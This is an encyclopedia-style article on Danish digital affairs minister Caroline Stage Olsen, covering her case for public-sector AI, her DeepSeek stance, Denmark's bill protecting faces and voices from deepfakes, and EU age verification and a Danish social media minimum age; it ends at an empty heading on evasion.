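# Caroline Stage Olsen on AI and digital regulation

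## Her career, her office and her case for using AI

Caroline Stage Olsen, whom Danish sources often call Caroline Stage, is a member of the Danish parliament (the Folketing) for the Moderates (Moderaterne), the centrist party of the foreign minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen. She was Denmark's Minister for Digital Affairs from August 2024 to June 2026. Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025, and she spoke for it on digital policy, including children's access to social media. In November 2026 she became her party's spokesperson on defence and culture, according to B.T.'s *Tidligere minister for Moderaterne bliver forsvarsordfører* (2026). The culture post involves her in talks on a national media agreement.

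She became minister for digital affairs on 29 August 2024 without a seat in the Folketing. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*, Christina Egelund, a fellow Moderate and the minister for higher education and science, was acting minister from 20 January 2026, when Stage Olsen went on maternity leave. Stage Olsen broke off her leave to campaign in the March 2026 general election and won a seat in East Jutland with 3,751 personal votes. A centre-left government took over in June with four Moderate ministers, but she was not one of them. She went back on leave and took up her seat at the end of October. One Danish report wrongly says that voters "re-elected" her in March. B.T.'s *Tidligere moderat minister vender tilbage fra barselsorlov* (2026) describes it as her first election and quotes her saying that she had not sat in the Folketing before.

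The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister for Digital Affairs* lists her earlier work in local politics and corporate government affairs. She sat on Copenhagen's city council from 2014 to 2020 and worked for the national standards body Dansk Standard. From December 2016 to February 2023 she handled government affairs for the tobacco company BAT, and from October 2020 she also chaired the tobacco producers' association. She then became the Moderates' head of politics and was a special adviser in the foreign ministry for the last weeks before her appointment.

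### What the minister and the presidency could decide

A Danish digital minister brings bills on digital matters to the Folketing, answers to its committee on digitalisation and IT, and is responsible for the Agency for Digital Government and Statistics Denmark, the two institutions named on the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Publications* page. Denmark has fairly little freedom to set its own rules on AI, because the main law is an EU regulation that applies there directly. For example, the bill that Stage Olsen introduced on 26 February 2025 could settle who would police the AI practices that EU law forbids, and with what powers, but not which practices were forbidden. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025), her introduction of the bill, proposed three bodies for the task: the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration. The resulting act has applied since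 2 August 2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird. A broader successor was due in the Folketing on 17 March 2026, during her leave, but the election halted it.

Other ministers were responsible for much of what outsiders took for her policy. The justice minister was responsible for data protection law, and the Ministry for Resilience and Preparedness for cybersecurity. The well-known Danish plan against deepfakes (realistic images, video or recordings of a person, made or altered by AI) came from the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt. Municipalities and regions run most of the services in which the government wanted to use AI, so national plans for those services needed their agreement.

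The government created the ministry in 2022 to cover digitalisation and gender equality, and it became purely digital when Stage Olsen arrived. In June 2026 the new government merged it with the ministry for higher education and science. Stage Olsen objected at the handover ceremony. Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026), citing the newspaper Berlingske, quotes her as saying that "digitalisation is not a niche area" and reports her view that it was ultimately about Denmark's future. She thought it a mistake to turn an independent ministry into a hyphen in the name of a larger one. Egelund, who took over the combined post, told the broadcaster TV 2 that the merger made sense politically and professionally, since AI lies where research and digitalisation meet and students already use it every day. Neither was a detached judge, as Egelund had already run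 both areas as acting minister and Stage Olsen was defending the department she was losing. The dispute is also hard to settle on principle, because a separate minister gives a subject its own voice in cabinet, while a merged one may have more resources.

The Council presidency gave her a different kind of influence. In the Council, the governments of the member states negotiate and adopt EU law, and the presidency passes to a new country every six months. The presiding country runs most of the ministers' meetings, decides much of what they discuss, drafts compromise texts and negotiates with the European Parliament on the Council's behalf. It cannot propose laws, which is the European Commission's job, or adopt them without the support of enough other governments and, for most laws, the Parliament. Stage Olsen's stated aim fit those limits. She told members of the Parliament in July 2025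 that she would use the presidency to put the protection of minors online "on top of the agenda" and set a political ambition for later years (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*).

Two EU laws set much of the framework for Danish digital policy. The first, the AI Act of 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and systems that exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable people. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, decide admission to education or keep critical digital infrastructure safe, must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. Chatbots and other limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, while spam filters face no requirements. The Act also has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. The bans took effect in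 February 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for the high-risk rules.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act on illegal content once they know of it and to explain their moderation decisions to users. The very largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Commission supervises those platforms, and national authorities supervise most of the others. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Stage Olsen spoke in Brussels on 14 July 2025 at the launch of the Commission's guidelines on that article, as her speaking notes, *Digitaliseringsminister Caroline Stages talepapir* (2025), show.

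### Why she wanted Denmark to use more AI

The fullest official statement of her case for using AI is *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024), the strategic approach to AI that her ministry published that December. The government as a whole signed the foreword, so the document is only partly evidence of her own views. Its general position is that society should be "more worried about doing too little than about doing a little too much". Its three principles are that citizens' fundamental rights come first in the development and use of AI, that Danish companies should be able to compete globally, and that the Danish public sector should lead the world in using the technology.

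Four initiatives followed from this:

- a task force to spread AI through the public sector
- a research centre to advise authorities and companies on responsible use
- a secure platform for building Danish language models
- the free release of Danish text for training such models

Together they had about 133 million kroner (18 million euros) for the years to 2027. Nearly half of that, 62.5 million kroner, came from a political agreement made in February 2024, six months before Stage Olsen took office, so she inherited a good part of the programme.

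The government argued that developing and using AI quickly would give Danish and European companies a competitive advantage, and that Denmark started from a strong position. In 2023, 15 percent of Danish companies used AI, against 8 percent across the EU, and by 2024 the Danish share had reached 28 percent. These figures include any company that uses AI at all, most commonly to produce and analyse text. A company that drafts its letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its production around AI, so the figures are weak evidence of how much companies have gained. Stage Olsen told Kroet that Europe had to simplify its rules for its own sake, whatever Washington wanted, and "stand on our own feet".

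Her most direct argument for AI concerned public services. In *Caroline Stage Olsens tale ved SMVdanmarks Christiansborgmøde* (2025), a speech to an association of small businesses on 22 October, she said that Denmark's ageing population and a less secure world both require more resources, while nearly everyone who can work already does. The state therefore could not simply hire more people, she argued, and had to get more from those it had. She said AI would play "a key role" in that, alongside simpler public IT systems and better reuse of data. Her examples were everyday tasks, such as small firms copying figures by hand from their payroll systems into a public website. She compared politicians' earlier, disappointing campaigns against red tape to repeatedly fetching the lawnmower but setting the blades a little higher each time.

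The strategic approach adds examples from health care. AI can replace one of the two specialists who assess each breast cancer screening image. It can also help emergency call staff notice signs of cardiac arrest, and speech recognition could reduce the time home care staff spend writing up their visits.

In June 2025 the government, Local Government Denmark (the association of the municipalities) and Danish Regions jointly set a formal target for these time savings. They aimed to free at least 50 million working hours across the public sector by 2035, equal to at least 30,000 full-time posts. Stage Olsen belonged to the government, but the target was not hers alone. The three parties announced it in *More time for what truly matters* (2025), a vision from the Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector. The strategic approach had asked the task force for a 2030 figure,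 but the vision moved the deadline to 2035 and promised only that "a significant part" would come by 2030. It also tied the goal to the removal of obstacles, above all unclear and outdated law, and left open whether the freed hours would fill vacancies, improve services or fund other priorities.

CBS's *Staten taler om at fjerne 30.000 årsværk*, a commentary from Copenhagen Business School, welcomes the intention but objects that the task force did not make clear how it reached 30,000, and doubts that anyone will ever be able to measure the result. The second objection seems more serious, because measuring the time AI frees requires knowing how long a task took before and separating the software's effect from other changes in the workplace. The vision does cite a survey in which public employees estimated that administration and coordination took up more than 40 percent of their working time.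 That suggests there is time to save, but the survey does not show how much of it AI can save.

Much of her reasoning rested on trust. In a written answer to the Folketing's digital committee on 21 May 2025, she said that responsible AI which people trust was decisive for "broad and fast" uptake, and that trust could itself make companies more competitive. On this view, rules help a technology spread because people and firms hold back from tools they distrust, which is a large part of why she could argue for both faster adoption and regulation. In an answer of 12 August 2025, she similarly said that the public sector could keep the trust of citizens and companies only if their rights were protected. She also acknowledged in that answer that the task force had drawn up no separate ethical principles for its own work. Its vision does contain six guiding principles for the use of AI, one of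 which covers ethics and fundamental rights.

The evidence that Danes are ready to trust AI is only suggestive. In February 2024, before Stage Olsen took office, the ministry and the foundation TrygFonden brought together 356 people, chosen to represent the population, for two days of discussion. In a survey beforehand, 78 percent of about 1,500 respondents expected AI to benefit Danish companies over the next 20 years, 55 percent expected it to benefit people like themselves, and 45 percent expected it to benefit employees. After the discussion, the most worried participants were less worried, the most enthusiastic were less enthusiastic, and the group as a whole was somewhat more favourable. A majority also wanted regulation, which fits Stage Olsen's argument rather well. But only about 6 percent of the more than 25,000 people who were sent the questionnaire answered it, and they may well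 have been more interested in technology than the rest.

Her last argument concerned dependence on foreign technology firms. In a speech of 23 October 2025, *Caroline Stage Olsens tale ved eventet Open Source and the European Union*, she credited Mario Draghi with waking Europe up through his report on the EU's weak competitiveness, and Donald Trump with doing so by showing how fast the world can change. She wanted "genuine freedom to choose between products and services", not a future without the big technology companies. Digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country relies on, was also one of four focus areas in the national digital strategy for 2026 to 2029 that she presented to the Folketing in a letter of 10 June 2025.

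For AI, this mainly meant language. American companies build most large language models and train them chiefly on English text, and the strategic approach warned that such models can reinforce American cultural values and work less well in Denmark. It proposed small, specialised Danish models for settings such as hospitals and municipal offices. The funding was too small for anyone to expect a Danish rival to the leading American systems. The country's new supercomputer for AI, Gefion, is in Denmark, but the American chipmaker Nvidia is a partner in it.

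Her own ministry tested the idea on its office software. In mid-2025 she announced that it would move from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative, and wrote that Danes must never become "so dependent on so few that we can no longer act freely", as quoted in Computing's *Denmark's Digital Ministry shifts from Microsoft to LibreOffice in push for sovereignty*. More than half the staff were to switch within a month and everyone during the autumn, according to The Record's *Danish government agency to ditch Microsoft software in push for digital independence*. Early reports that the ministry would also drop Windows were mistaken, as Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows* explains. By her October speech, the full switch she had announced for that autumn had become "a small-scale pilot test" with some employees, though she expected more experiments in the coming years.

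### DeepSeek

Early in 2025, members of the Folketing asked Stage Olsen what she would do about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose use was growing fast. Dina Raabjerg, a Conservative, asked whether Denmark should worry after another EU country blocked the service over a lack of information about how it used and stored personal data. In her reply of 25 February, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 4. februar 2025* (2025), Stage Olsen said this type of product caused her "real concern" and that state employees were already barred from using DeepSeek on their work devices. She referred questions about the Data Protection Agency to the justice minister.

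Stage Olsen gave a fuller account on 12 March, when Mette Thiesen of the Danish People's Party had her called to an open committee hearing. Thiesen pointed out that the EU had no data agreement with China and asked whether the minister would seek a ban, in Denmark or across the EU. According to Stage Olsen's notes for the hearing, *Digitaliseringsminister Caroline Stages talepapir* (2025), the state's IT provider, Statens It, had blocked DeepSeek on its users' work computers on 13 February, following recommendations from the national resilience agency. For phones, it had recommended that users remove the app, which is a little weaker than the ban described in her written answer. The Folketing's leadership had banned DeepSeek on every device it issued.

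She worried that whatever users typed into the DeepSeek app might reach the Chinese state, because Chinese security law lets the authorities collect information from Chinese companies. She advised people to think carefully before putting confidential or sensitive information into any language model, whatever its origin, and passed on the resilience agency's advice to avoid apps from suppliers they did not trust. She also distinguished the app from DeepSeek's model, which was openly available. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer without an internet connection could use it without sending data to the company.

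She would not download DeepSeek on her work phone or her private one, but she thought an outright ban went too far. The notes contain little argument for this position beyond the remark that the debate about AI is not black and white. Still, it fits the rest of her case. If the danger lies in the data that people hand over, keeping the app off government machines and warning everyone else deals with much of it and leaves private users free to choose. But this relies on private users taking the advice, and many of those driving the growth Thiesen described had presumably not thought much about the matter.

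### Advanced AI and loss of control

In these speeches and answers, Stage Olsen discussed near-term risks: leaked data, infringed rights, unclear rules and reliance on a few suppliers. A search of the ministerial answers and speeches that the Folketing publishes found no statement by her on superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), loss of human control or existential risk. The search did not cover news reports or interviews, so she may have addressed these subjects there. Her silence in the parliamentary papers is not evidence of what she thinks, particularly because a minister's answers depend on what members ask.

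Mona Juul, a Conservative member, put such a question to Stage Olsen's predecessor, Marie Bjerre, in November 2023, asking what would follow if AI surpassed the human brain and whether Denmark should already regulate with that in mind. In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF) stillet den 9. november 2023*, Bjerre (2023) replied that it was uncertain whether this would ever happen, but that she could not imagine society staying unchanged if it did. She wanted rules that hold people responsible for how they develop and use AI, and thought it unwise for the EU to try to slow the technology down alone. Bjerre gave this answer nine months before Stage Olsen took office, so it cannot be taken as Stage Olsen's view.

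## Deepfakes and the Danish bill on faces and voices

The Danish plan against deepfakes would give people a right over realistic copies of their face and voice. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, a Moderate like Stage Olsen, led the work as culture minister in 2025. The current culture minister, Zenia Stampe of the Social Liberals (Radikale Venstre), introduced the bill in the Folketing on 8 October 2026.

Stage Olsen belonged to the government that negotiated the plan, and her party signed it, but her own record on deepfakes appears thin. Engel-Schmidt sent out the draft, and members of the Folketing put their questions about it to the culture minister. The reasoning behind the draft resembles hers on AI in general. The Ministry of Culture feared that convincing fakes would make people doubt genuine recordings and so damage the trust that democracy depends on, much as she argued that people take up AI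 only if they trust it. She therefore probably supported the bill but did not write it. It now falls within her field because of her new post as the Moderates' culture spokesperson.

### How the bill reached the Folketing

Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025. The culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) lists the three governing parties and six others, from the Denmark Democrats on the right to the Red-Green Alliance on the left. Stampe's party, then in opposition, was one of the six, which may help explain why the plan survived a change of government.

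Engel-Schmidt (2025) told the Folketing's culture committee on 7 July, in *Orientering om offentlig høring over forslag til lov om ændring af lov*, that a draft of the bill was out for consultation until 21 August. The draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, but a later version moved the date to 1 July. Denmark also had to notify the European Commission, because EU governments must submit certain draft rules on online services before adopting them.

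The Commission replied on 3 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark* calls the reply an opinion under Article 5(2) of the notification directive, while the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) calls it "comments", which is the more exact word. A government must take comments under that article into account as far as possible, but it can still legislate. A "detailed opinion", the Commission's stronger instrument, would have obliged Denmark to wait longer.

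A general election followed in March and a new government in June. The proposal was still a draft on 1 June, so the already widespread descriptions of it as Danish law were wrong. Stampe hopes the law can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), but the Folketing has to pass it first.

### What the bill would forbid

The October bill's main measure is a ban on sharing realistic digital imitations of people's looks and voices without their consent. Stampe's main aim is to make platforms remove these imitations quickly. Most of the detailed rules described here come from the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the Ministry of Culture's version with the July 2026 start date, and the October bill may differ on some of them.

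The general protection is in a new section 73a of the Copyright Act. It covers a person's appearance, voice and movements. One trait, such as a distinctive voice, can be enough if people would recognise the person from it. The protection applies to everyone, including foreigners, and lasts until 50 years after their death. It covers convincing imitations made with any technology, from a simple edit to an AI model.

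The ban covers only "realistic" imitations, meaning those that people could confuse with a real recording. In the ministry's examples, a copy of someone with neon green skin and pink eyes would fall outside the ban, but one with discreet fangs or elven ears might still be covered. A digital portrait that looks like a drawing or painting would also fall outside it, and a video clearly labelled as artificial normally would too. Honest users can therefore comply easily by adding a clear label, but the label may also leave a person with no claim under section 73a against an unwelcome fake of themselves.

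The ban applies to sharing imitations with the public. People could still make them and show them at a private party, and news media could reproduce a fake that was already public when they needed it to report on current events. Consent has to be voluntary, specific and informed, and whoever publishes the imitation has to prove that consent was given. The person imitated can withdraw consent at any time, but only for later publication.

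Danish law already covers some deepfakes. The Criminal Code punishes identity theft, including improper manipulation of another person's appearance, with a fine or up to six months in prison. Defamation is also a crime, and an unwritten principle, which the ministry traced to a 1965 Supreme Court judgment, bars the commercial use of someone's image without consent. Section 73a would be easier to use, because the victim would not have to show intent, impropriety or a commercial purpose. It would carry no criminal penalty, but victims could sue for compensation, and a court could order the imitation removed from the platform or other medium.

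Section 65a gives performers a separate right covering realistic digital imitations of their performances. The ministry was thinking particularly of tracks that copy a singer's voice and compete with the singer's own music on streaming services. Legitimate cover recordings and live lookalike bands would remain lawful. The draft also extends the Copyright Act's protection to more performers. Until now, the Act has normally excluded acrobats and magicians because they do not perform a literary or artistic work. The ministry's reason for the change also involved AI, because a song generated by AI may not legally be a "work", and the person who sings it could then lose protection. Athletes would still have no protection for purely sporting performances.

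The performers' right is stronger than the general right in section 73a. A performer could claim payment for the use as well as damages, and organisations could license such imitations collectively. Online sharing services are already responsible for copyright infringements by their users, and the draft extends this rule to the performers' right but not to the general right.

### A faked video, from upload to removal

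Suppose someone uses AI and a photo from an Odense dentist's online profile to make a video in which she tells patients to stop taking their prescribed medicine. Posting the video publicly would breach the bill, because viewers could take it for real and she has not consented, but making it would not. Posting it would be a breach even if the uploader had shared it carelessly or meant no harm.

The dentist would then report the video to the platform under the DSA. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Danish draft is meant to activate the DSA's removal procedures, which cover content that is illegal under EU or national law. Her notice would need a precise and well-supported explanation of why the video was illegal. The bill would help her most at this step, because she could say that the video shows her, that it is fake and that she never agreed to it,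 without having to argue about honour or improper use.

The platform would have to assess the notice. Under the DSA, a notice gives a platform knowledge of illegal content if a diligent company can see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A platform that then leaves the content up can lose its protection from liability. The dentist's case should be clear enough to pass that test. If the platform took the video down, it would have to give the uploader its reasons. If it refused, the dentist could go to court for removal and compensation, and the uploader might still face prosecution for identity theft under the existing law.

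Even then, she would probably have to report new copies herself, and a platform might comply with a Danish rule by blocking the video only for viewers in Denmark. The bill would make her complaint simpler to write and harder to reject, but it would not speed up the platform's review.

### Satire

Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of those in power or of society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill also contains both the exemption and this limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

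The ministry's examples of what would cross the line include a realistic fake of the chief of police calling for vigilante justice and one of a well-known person urging the public to make particular large financial transactions. Harm to reputation would have to be especially serious under the ministry's standard, such as a risk that the person imitated would lose their job. The ministry also wanted the joke to be clear from both picture and sound, since people often watch videos on social media with the sound off. It would not matter whether the publisher knew that the content was misleading.

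Stampe has described a case of her own that shows how hard this is to apply. Someone turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that even if such a video is labelled "satire" at the end or posted on a satire page, she still found it deeply intrusive to see her own face and body manipulated. Under the ministry's draft, a video like that might well stay up. If it was mainly satirical, she would have to show that it posed a serious danger, not just that it was intrusive, and under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, politicians are expected to tolerate more than others.

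She accepted that the line would be difficult to draw and said the courts should draw it. In practice a platform would usually decide first, perhaps long before any judge. It could delete legitimate satire out of caution, or carelessly accept the label of satire as an excuse. The DSA's test gives platforms some room to leave borderline jokes up, because their illegality is not obvious. That protects satire but makes the new right weakest where the person imitated is a public figure.

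Justitia, a Danish think tank concerned with the rule of law and free speech, objected to the limit itself during the consultation. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question to the culture minister, relays its worry that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", so the rule could create uncertainty for satire and criticism of power. The member who asked it also wanted to know whether the government had documented any deepfakes that had threatened democracy in Denmark.

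In its notes to the later draft, the ministry explains that the term covers untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could harm someone's life, health, reputation or property. This answers only part of Justitia's objection. Much good satire is plainly untrue and meant to hurt a reputation, so whether it is allowed depends almost entirely on how serious the harm must be. The government thought the ban compatible with freedom of expression because it covers only imitations that people could mistake for reality. The government may be right, but the ministry knew of no judgment from the European Court of Human Rights that dealt directly with such imitations.

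Stampe has mentioned the documented case of Karsten Hønge, a Socialist People's Party politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. This is decent evidence that the abuse happens on some scale, but it does not show how many people believed the posts or whether the posts changed anyone's views.

### Is copyright the right law?

Supporters of the bill complain that requests to Instagram, TikTok and other large platforms to take content down rarely work. The Danish experts interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Denmark leads EU push to copyright faces in fight against deepfakes* agreed. The head of the organisation Digital Accountability, Ask Hesby Holm, found a change to copyright law interesting because artists have had more success than ordinary citizens in getting material removed. He also thought the DSA's removal provisions were unclear.

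Critics mostly share the bill's aim. Hugenholtz (2025), in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, argued that the idea was right but the legal framework was wrong. Copyright protects what people create, and critics fear that treating a face or voice, which is part of who a person is, as intellectual property could turn it into something to trade. On 14 October 2025, a member of the Folketing put Hugenholtz's criticism to the culture minister. The member saw an apparent paradox in using copyright to stop people from sharing something, when it traditionally helps them share and exploit creative content through licences and payment (Folketinget, 2025).

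The worry about trade has some basis in the text. The ministry wrote that a person could transfer by agreement both the consent and the right to use an imitation later, so an unknown actor with little bargaining power might sign away a good deal. But the draft rules out collective licensing for the general right because that right is so closely tied to the person. A person can also withdraw consent, though they might still be liable for breach of contract. Actors and models already sell the use of their faces, so the bill would not create this market, but it could give it a firmer legal form.

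The ministry said it chose the Copyright Act because the general right is closely related to the one for performers, and because the Act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. It conceded a fair part of the critics' point by also proposing to rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act", since the new rights are not strictly copyright and one of them belongs among personal rights.

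The critics of section 73a seem to have the stronger argument. The DSA applies to any content that national law makes illegal, so a right to one's own likeness in another statute could trigger the same removal procedure. Sharing services' special responsibility for copyright infringements might have justified putting the right in the Copyright Act, but it would help only performers. The remaining justification is the hope that platforms will take complaints based on the Copyright Act more seriously. That is possible, but artists' greater success may be due as much to their organisations and lawyers as to the law they cite.

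Despite these objections, the right would help someone like the dentist, because a clear rule in an awkward part of the law would be better than the present mixture of criminal, marketing and data protection law.

In May 2026, after Denmark's presidency had ended, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as part of the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The ban applies earlier than the Danish bill, which does not restrict making imitations, and it does not depend on a victim finding and reporting the image. Danish criminal law already punishes individuals who make manipulated sexual material of others without justification, so the main change for Denmark is that the ban covers the AI systems themselves. The ban is also much narrower than the Danish bill. It does not cover the dentist's video, which is not sexual.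 For fakes like hers, the AI Act mainly requires disclosure that the content is artificial, whether or not the person shown has agreed to it.

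## Age checks and children's access to social media

Stage Olsen wanted lighter digital rules for companies in general, but stricter ones for platforms that children use. Her speaking notes for the launch of the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, held in Brussels on 14 July 2025, end with the line "No more nightclubs without bouncers." She argued that online platforms had for many years accepted a child's word about their age, while no shop would sell children alcohol, and no nightclub would let them in, just because they said they were over 18.

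She thought proper age checks would keep out children who were too young and let platforms give older children a version suited to their age. The EU's new age-verification app would take away the companies' technical excuses. She also promised to look immediately into a Danish minimum age for social media.

She cited a study by a Danish civil society organisation in which 48 percent of children had a social media profile before the age of 10 and 94 percent before they turned 13. She added that seven in ten Danish minors had claimed to be older than they were to get into a digital service. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' October 2025 white paper, *En tryg barndom i en digital virkelighed*, attributes the 94 percent figure to a 2024 survey by the children's charity Børns Vilkår and specifies that it refers to seventh-grade pupils. The figure on false ages comes from a survey of 997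 people aged 13 to 17, 71 percent of whom said they had done this.

By November, Stage Olsen was citing the profile figures less exactly. In an Associated Press interview published in Newsday (2025), she said that 94 percent of Danish children under 13 have a profile, and more than half of those under 10. But the 94 percent is the share of seventh-graders who had a profile before turning 13, not the share of all younger children who have one now, and the figure for those under 10 was 48 percent. B.T.'s *To ud af tre i alderen 9-12 er på platforme med aldersgrænse* (2026) gives a newer figure, with 65 percent of children aged 9 to 12 using a platform with an age limit of 13. That still supports her main point that an unchecked age limit does not keep most children out.

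She had been asking for EU rules on age checks since at least May 2025. In her view, platforms were not acting and the Commission should focus on enforcing its technology laws (Brandstätter, 2025, *Age-verification regulation at EU level is needed, Danish minister Stage says*). On 15 July, she presented the presidency's priorities to a European Parliament committee and called for a stronger legal framework that could make age-verification tools mandatory (Kroet, 2025, *Denmark seeks stronger platform rules to protect minors online*). She also mentioned the Digital Fairness Act, a law the Commission was preparing. Responding to the industry's lobbying, she said these were the biggest companies in the world and "I think they will manage to find a solution" (Kroet, 2025).

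### How the EU's app should work

The app is meant to let people prove their age to a platform without telling it who they are. Users first prove their age to the app by uploading a passport or ID card, according to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen in Shepparton News. The app can then confirm to a platform that the user is above a certain age. The July 2025 prototype could show that someone was over 18 without revealing their exact age or identity, according to EUbusiness' *EU Commission issues guidelines for protecting children online* (2025). With a limit of 15, a platform should likewise learn only that the user has reached 15, not their name or date of birth.

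The Commission supplies the app as an open-source blueprint, which each country can adapt or build into its own digital identity wallet. According to Tsitsou (2026), the next version was to include zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove something is true without revealing the data behind it. Denmark was one of the first five countries to test the app. The Commission called the app ready in April 2026 and wanted it available to citizens by the end of the year (European Commission, *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026).

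Stage Olsen told the Associated Press that Denmark could not force technology companies to use its app, but could require them to verify ages properly. She said the European Commission could fine companies that failed to do so up to 6 percent of their global income.

### What the guidelines ask of platforms

The guidelines explain how platforms can meet their duty under Article 28 of the DSA to protect minors. They distinguish between self-declaration, where the platform takes the user's word, age estimation and age verification, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines to enforce protection of minors online* (2025) notes. In her letter to the Folketing's digital committee of 16 July, Stage Olsen listed the cases in which they point to verification:

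- sales of alcohol and tobacco, pornography and gambling
- services whose own terms require users to be over 18, such as dating sites
- services for which national law sets a minimum age
- other services with risks to minors that less intrusive measures cannot handle as effectively

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) are not binding. The Commission promises to use them as its benchmark when it judges platforms, but warns that following them does not automatically amount to compliance. Article 28 of the DSA does not oblige a platform to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The Commission confirmed in a 2026 recommendation that neither the DSA nor the guidelines set a minimum age. The Associated Press was therefore wrong to report that the DSA forbids children under 13 to hold social media accounts, a limit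 that comes from the platforms' own terms.

Stage Olsen wanted EU law to require age verification on social media in every case. This would go further than the guidelines, which largely let an ordinary social network assess its own risks and choose its age checks accordingly, unless the law sets a minimum age.

Denmark could not impose that requirement alone, because the government accepted that it could not pass stricter rules for the large platforms than the DSA did. In her letter, she argued that a Danish law could avoid this problem by setting a minimum age without placing any new duty directly on platforms, which would keep it outside the DSA's scope. The DSA would then oblige platforms to reduce the risk of younger children using their services, and the guidelines would point them to age verification. The plan relied on the Commission to enforce the platforms' obligations and, as Denmark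 later found, to allow the Danish law at all.

### The Jutland declaration

On 10 October 2025 Stage Olsen chaired an informal meeting of digital ministers in Horsens, Jutland, where most of them signed the Danish EU Presidency's *The Jutland Declaration* (2025). It calls for effective, privacy-preserving age verification on social media and other services that pose a significant risk to minors. It also calls for action against addictive design, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and better regulation of certain loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in video games. Under the declaration, parents should get better tools, including free parental controls that are on by default, but platforms should not be able to pass their responsibility on to parents.

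The declaration has no legal force and sets no age. It says only that assessments of a "digital majority age" could help show when children should be allowed on social media, and it supports von der Leyen's plan for an expert panel on the question. These limits probably made it easier to sign. Denmark had already gone further in June, when it co-signed a paper with France, Spain, Greece and others that called for such an age.

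Her ministry announced that "27 European countries" had signed the declaration. These were 25 EU member states plus Norway and Iceland (Council of the EU, 2025), though readers could easily take the figure to mean the whole EU. Belgium and Estonia did not sign. Belgium's federal minister, Vanessa Matz, wanted to, but the Flemish government objected, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*. Estonia thought age bans were unenforceable and preferred to enforce data protection law against platforms and teach children digital skills, according to *Estonia is the rare EU country opposing bans on children's social media*.

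The presidency's proposal on scanning private messages for child abuse material belonged to the justice minister, not to Stage Olsen.

### The Danish minimum age of 15

The October white paper proposed a minimum age of 15 for social media, with access from 13 if parents consented. On 7 November Stage Olsen presented a political agreement on that basis, backed by a majority in the Folketing. It was a plan of the whole government, and the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had publicly proposed the same age. Stage Olsen said Denmark would hurry but not move too quickly, because the law must leave no loopholes for the technology companies.

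She was no longer minister when the draft was ready. Her successor, Egelund, sent it out for consultation on 7 September 2026 and removed the exception for parents. The government planned to introduce the bill in early 2027 and bring it into force on 1 July that year, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen sender lovforslag om aldersgrænse på sociale platforme i høring* (2026).

Ten days later the Commission proposed an EU-wide law, the EU KIDS Act. It would keep children under 13 off social media and let children open their own accounts from 15. Children aged 13 and 14 could use only a "mini account" linked to a parent's account, with at most an hour of screen time a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The proposal is closer to the agreement Stage Olsen presented than to Egelund's draft because it gives parents a say from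 13.

The Commission then said it would not approve any new national laws restricting access to social media for the next 12 months. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the DSA, thought the Danish limit might now be three years away. B.T.'s *Minister vil udfordre EU-stop for dansk aldersgrænse på sociale platforme* (2026) quotes Egelund calling it unreasonable to leave children less protected in the meantime. She offered to drop the Danish law once common rules applied, but would not say whether she still expected the law to start in July 2027. At the end of 2026, Denmark has a draft law but no minimum age in force.

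Danish law already contains a weaker limit of 15. Since January 2024, companies that rely on consent to process the personal data of a child under 15 have had to get it from the child's parents. A platform can avoid this rule if it has another legal basis for using the data, which helps explain why the government wanted a limit on access itself.

### Privacy

Age verification affects adults too, because a platform cannot identify children without checking everyone. In *The Commission's approach to age assurance*, Stalla-Bourdillon argues that the Commission's guidelines overstate how proportionate age checks are and sideline data protection. According to Inside Privacy, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s in August 2026, partly because parliament had not provided enough privacy safeguards for the required age checks.

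Stage Olsen replied by pointing to the app, which should spare users from giving a social network their identity documents. That is a good answer where platforms use the app, but she conceded that nobody could make them use it, and TikTok and Meta already use video or photo selfies to estimate or check age. Her reply would be much stronger if the law required platforms to at least offer the app.

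### Evasion

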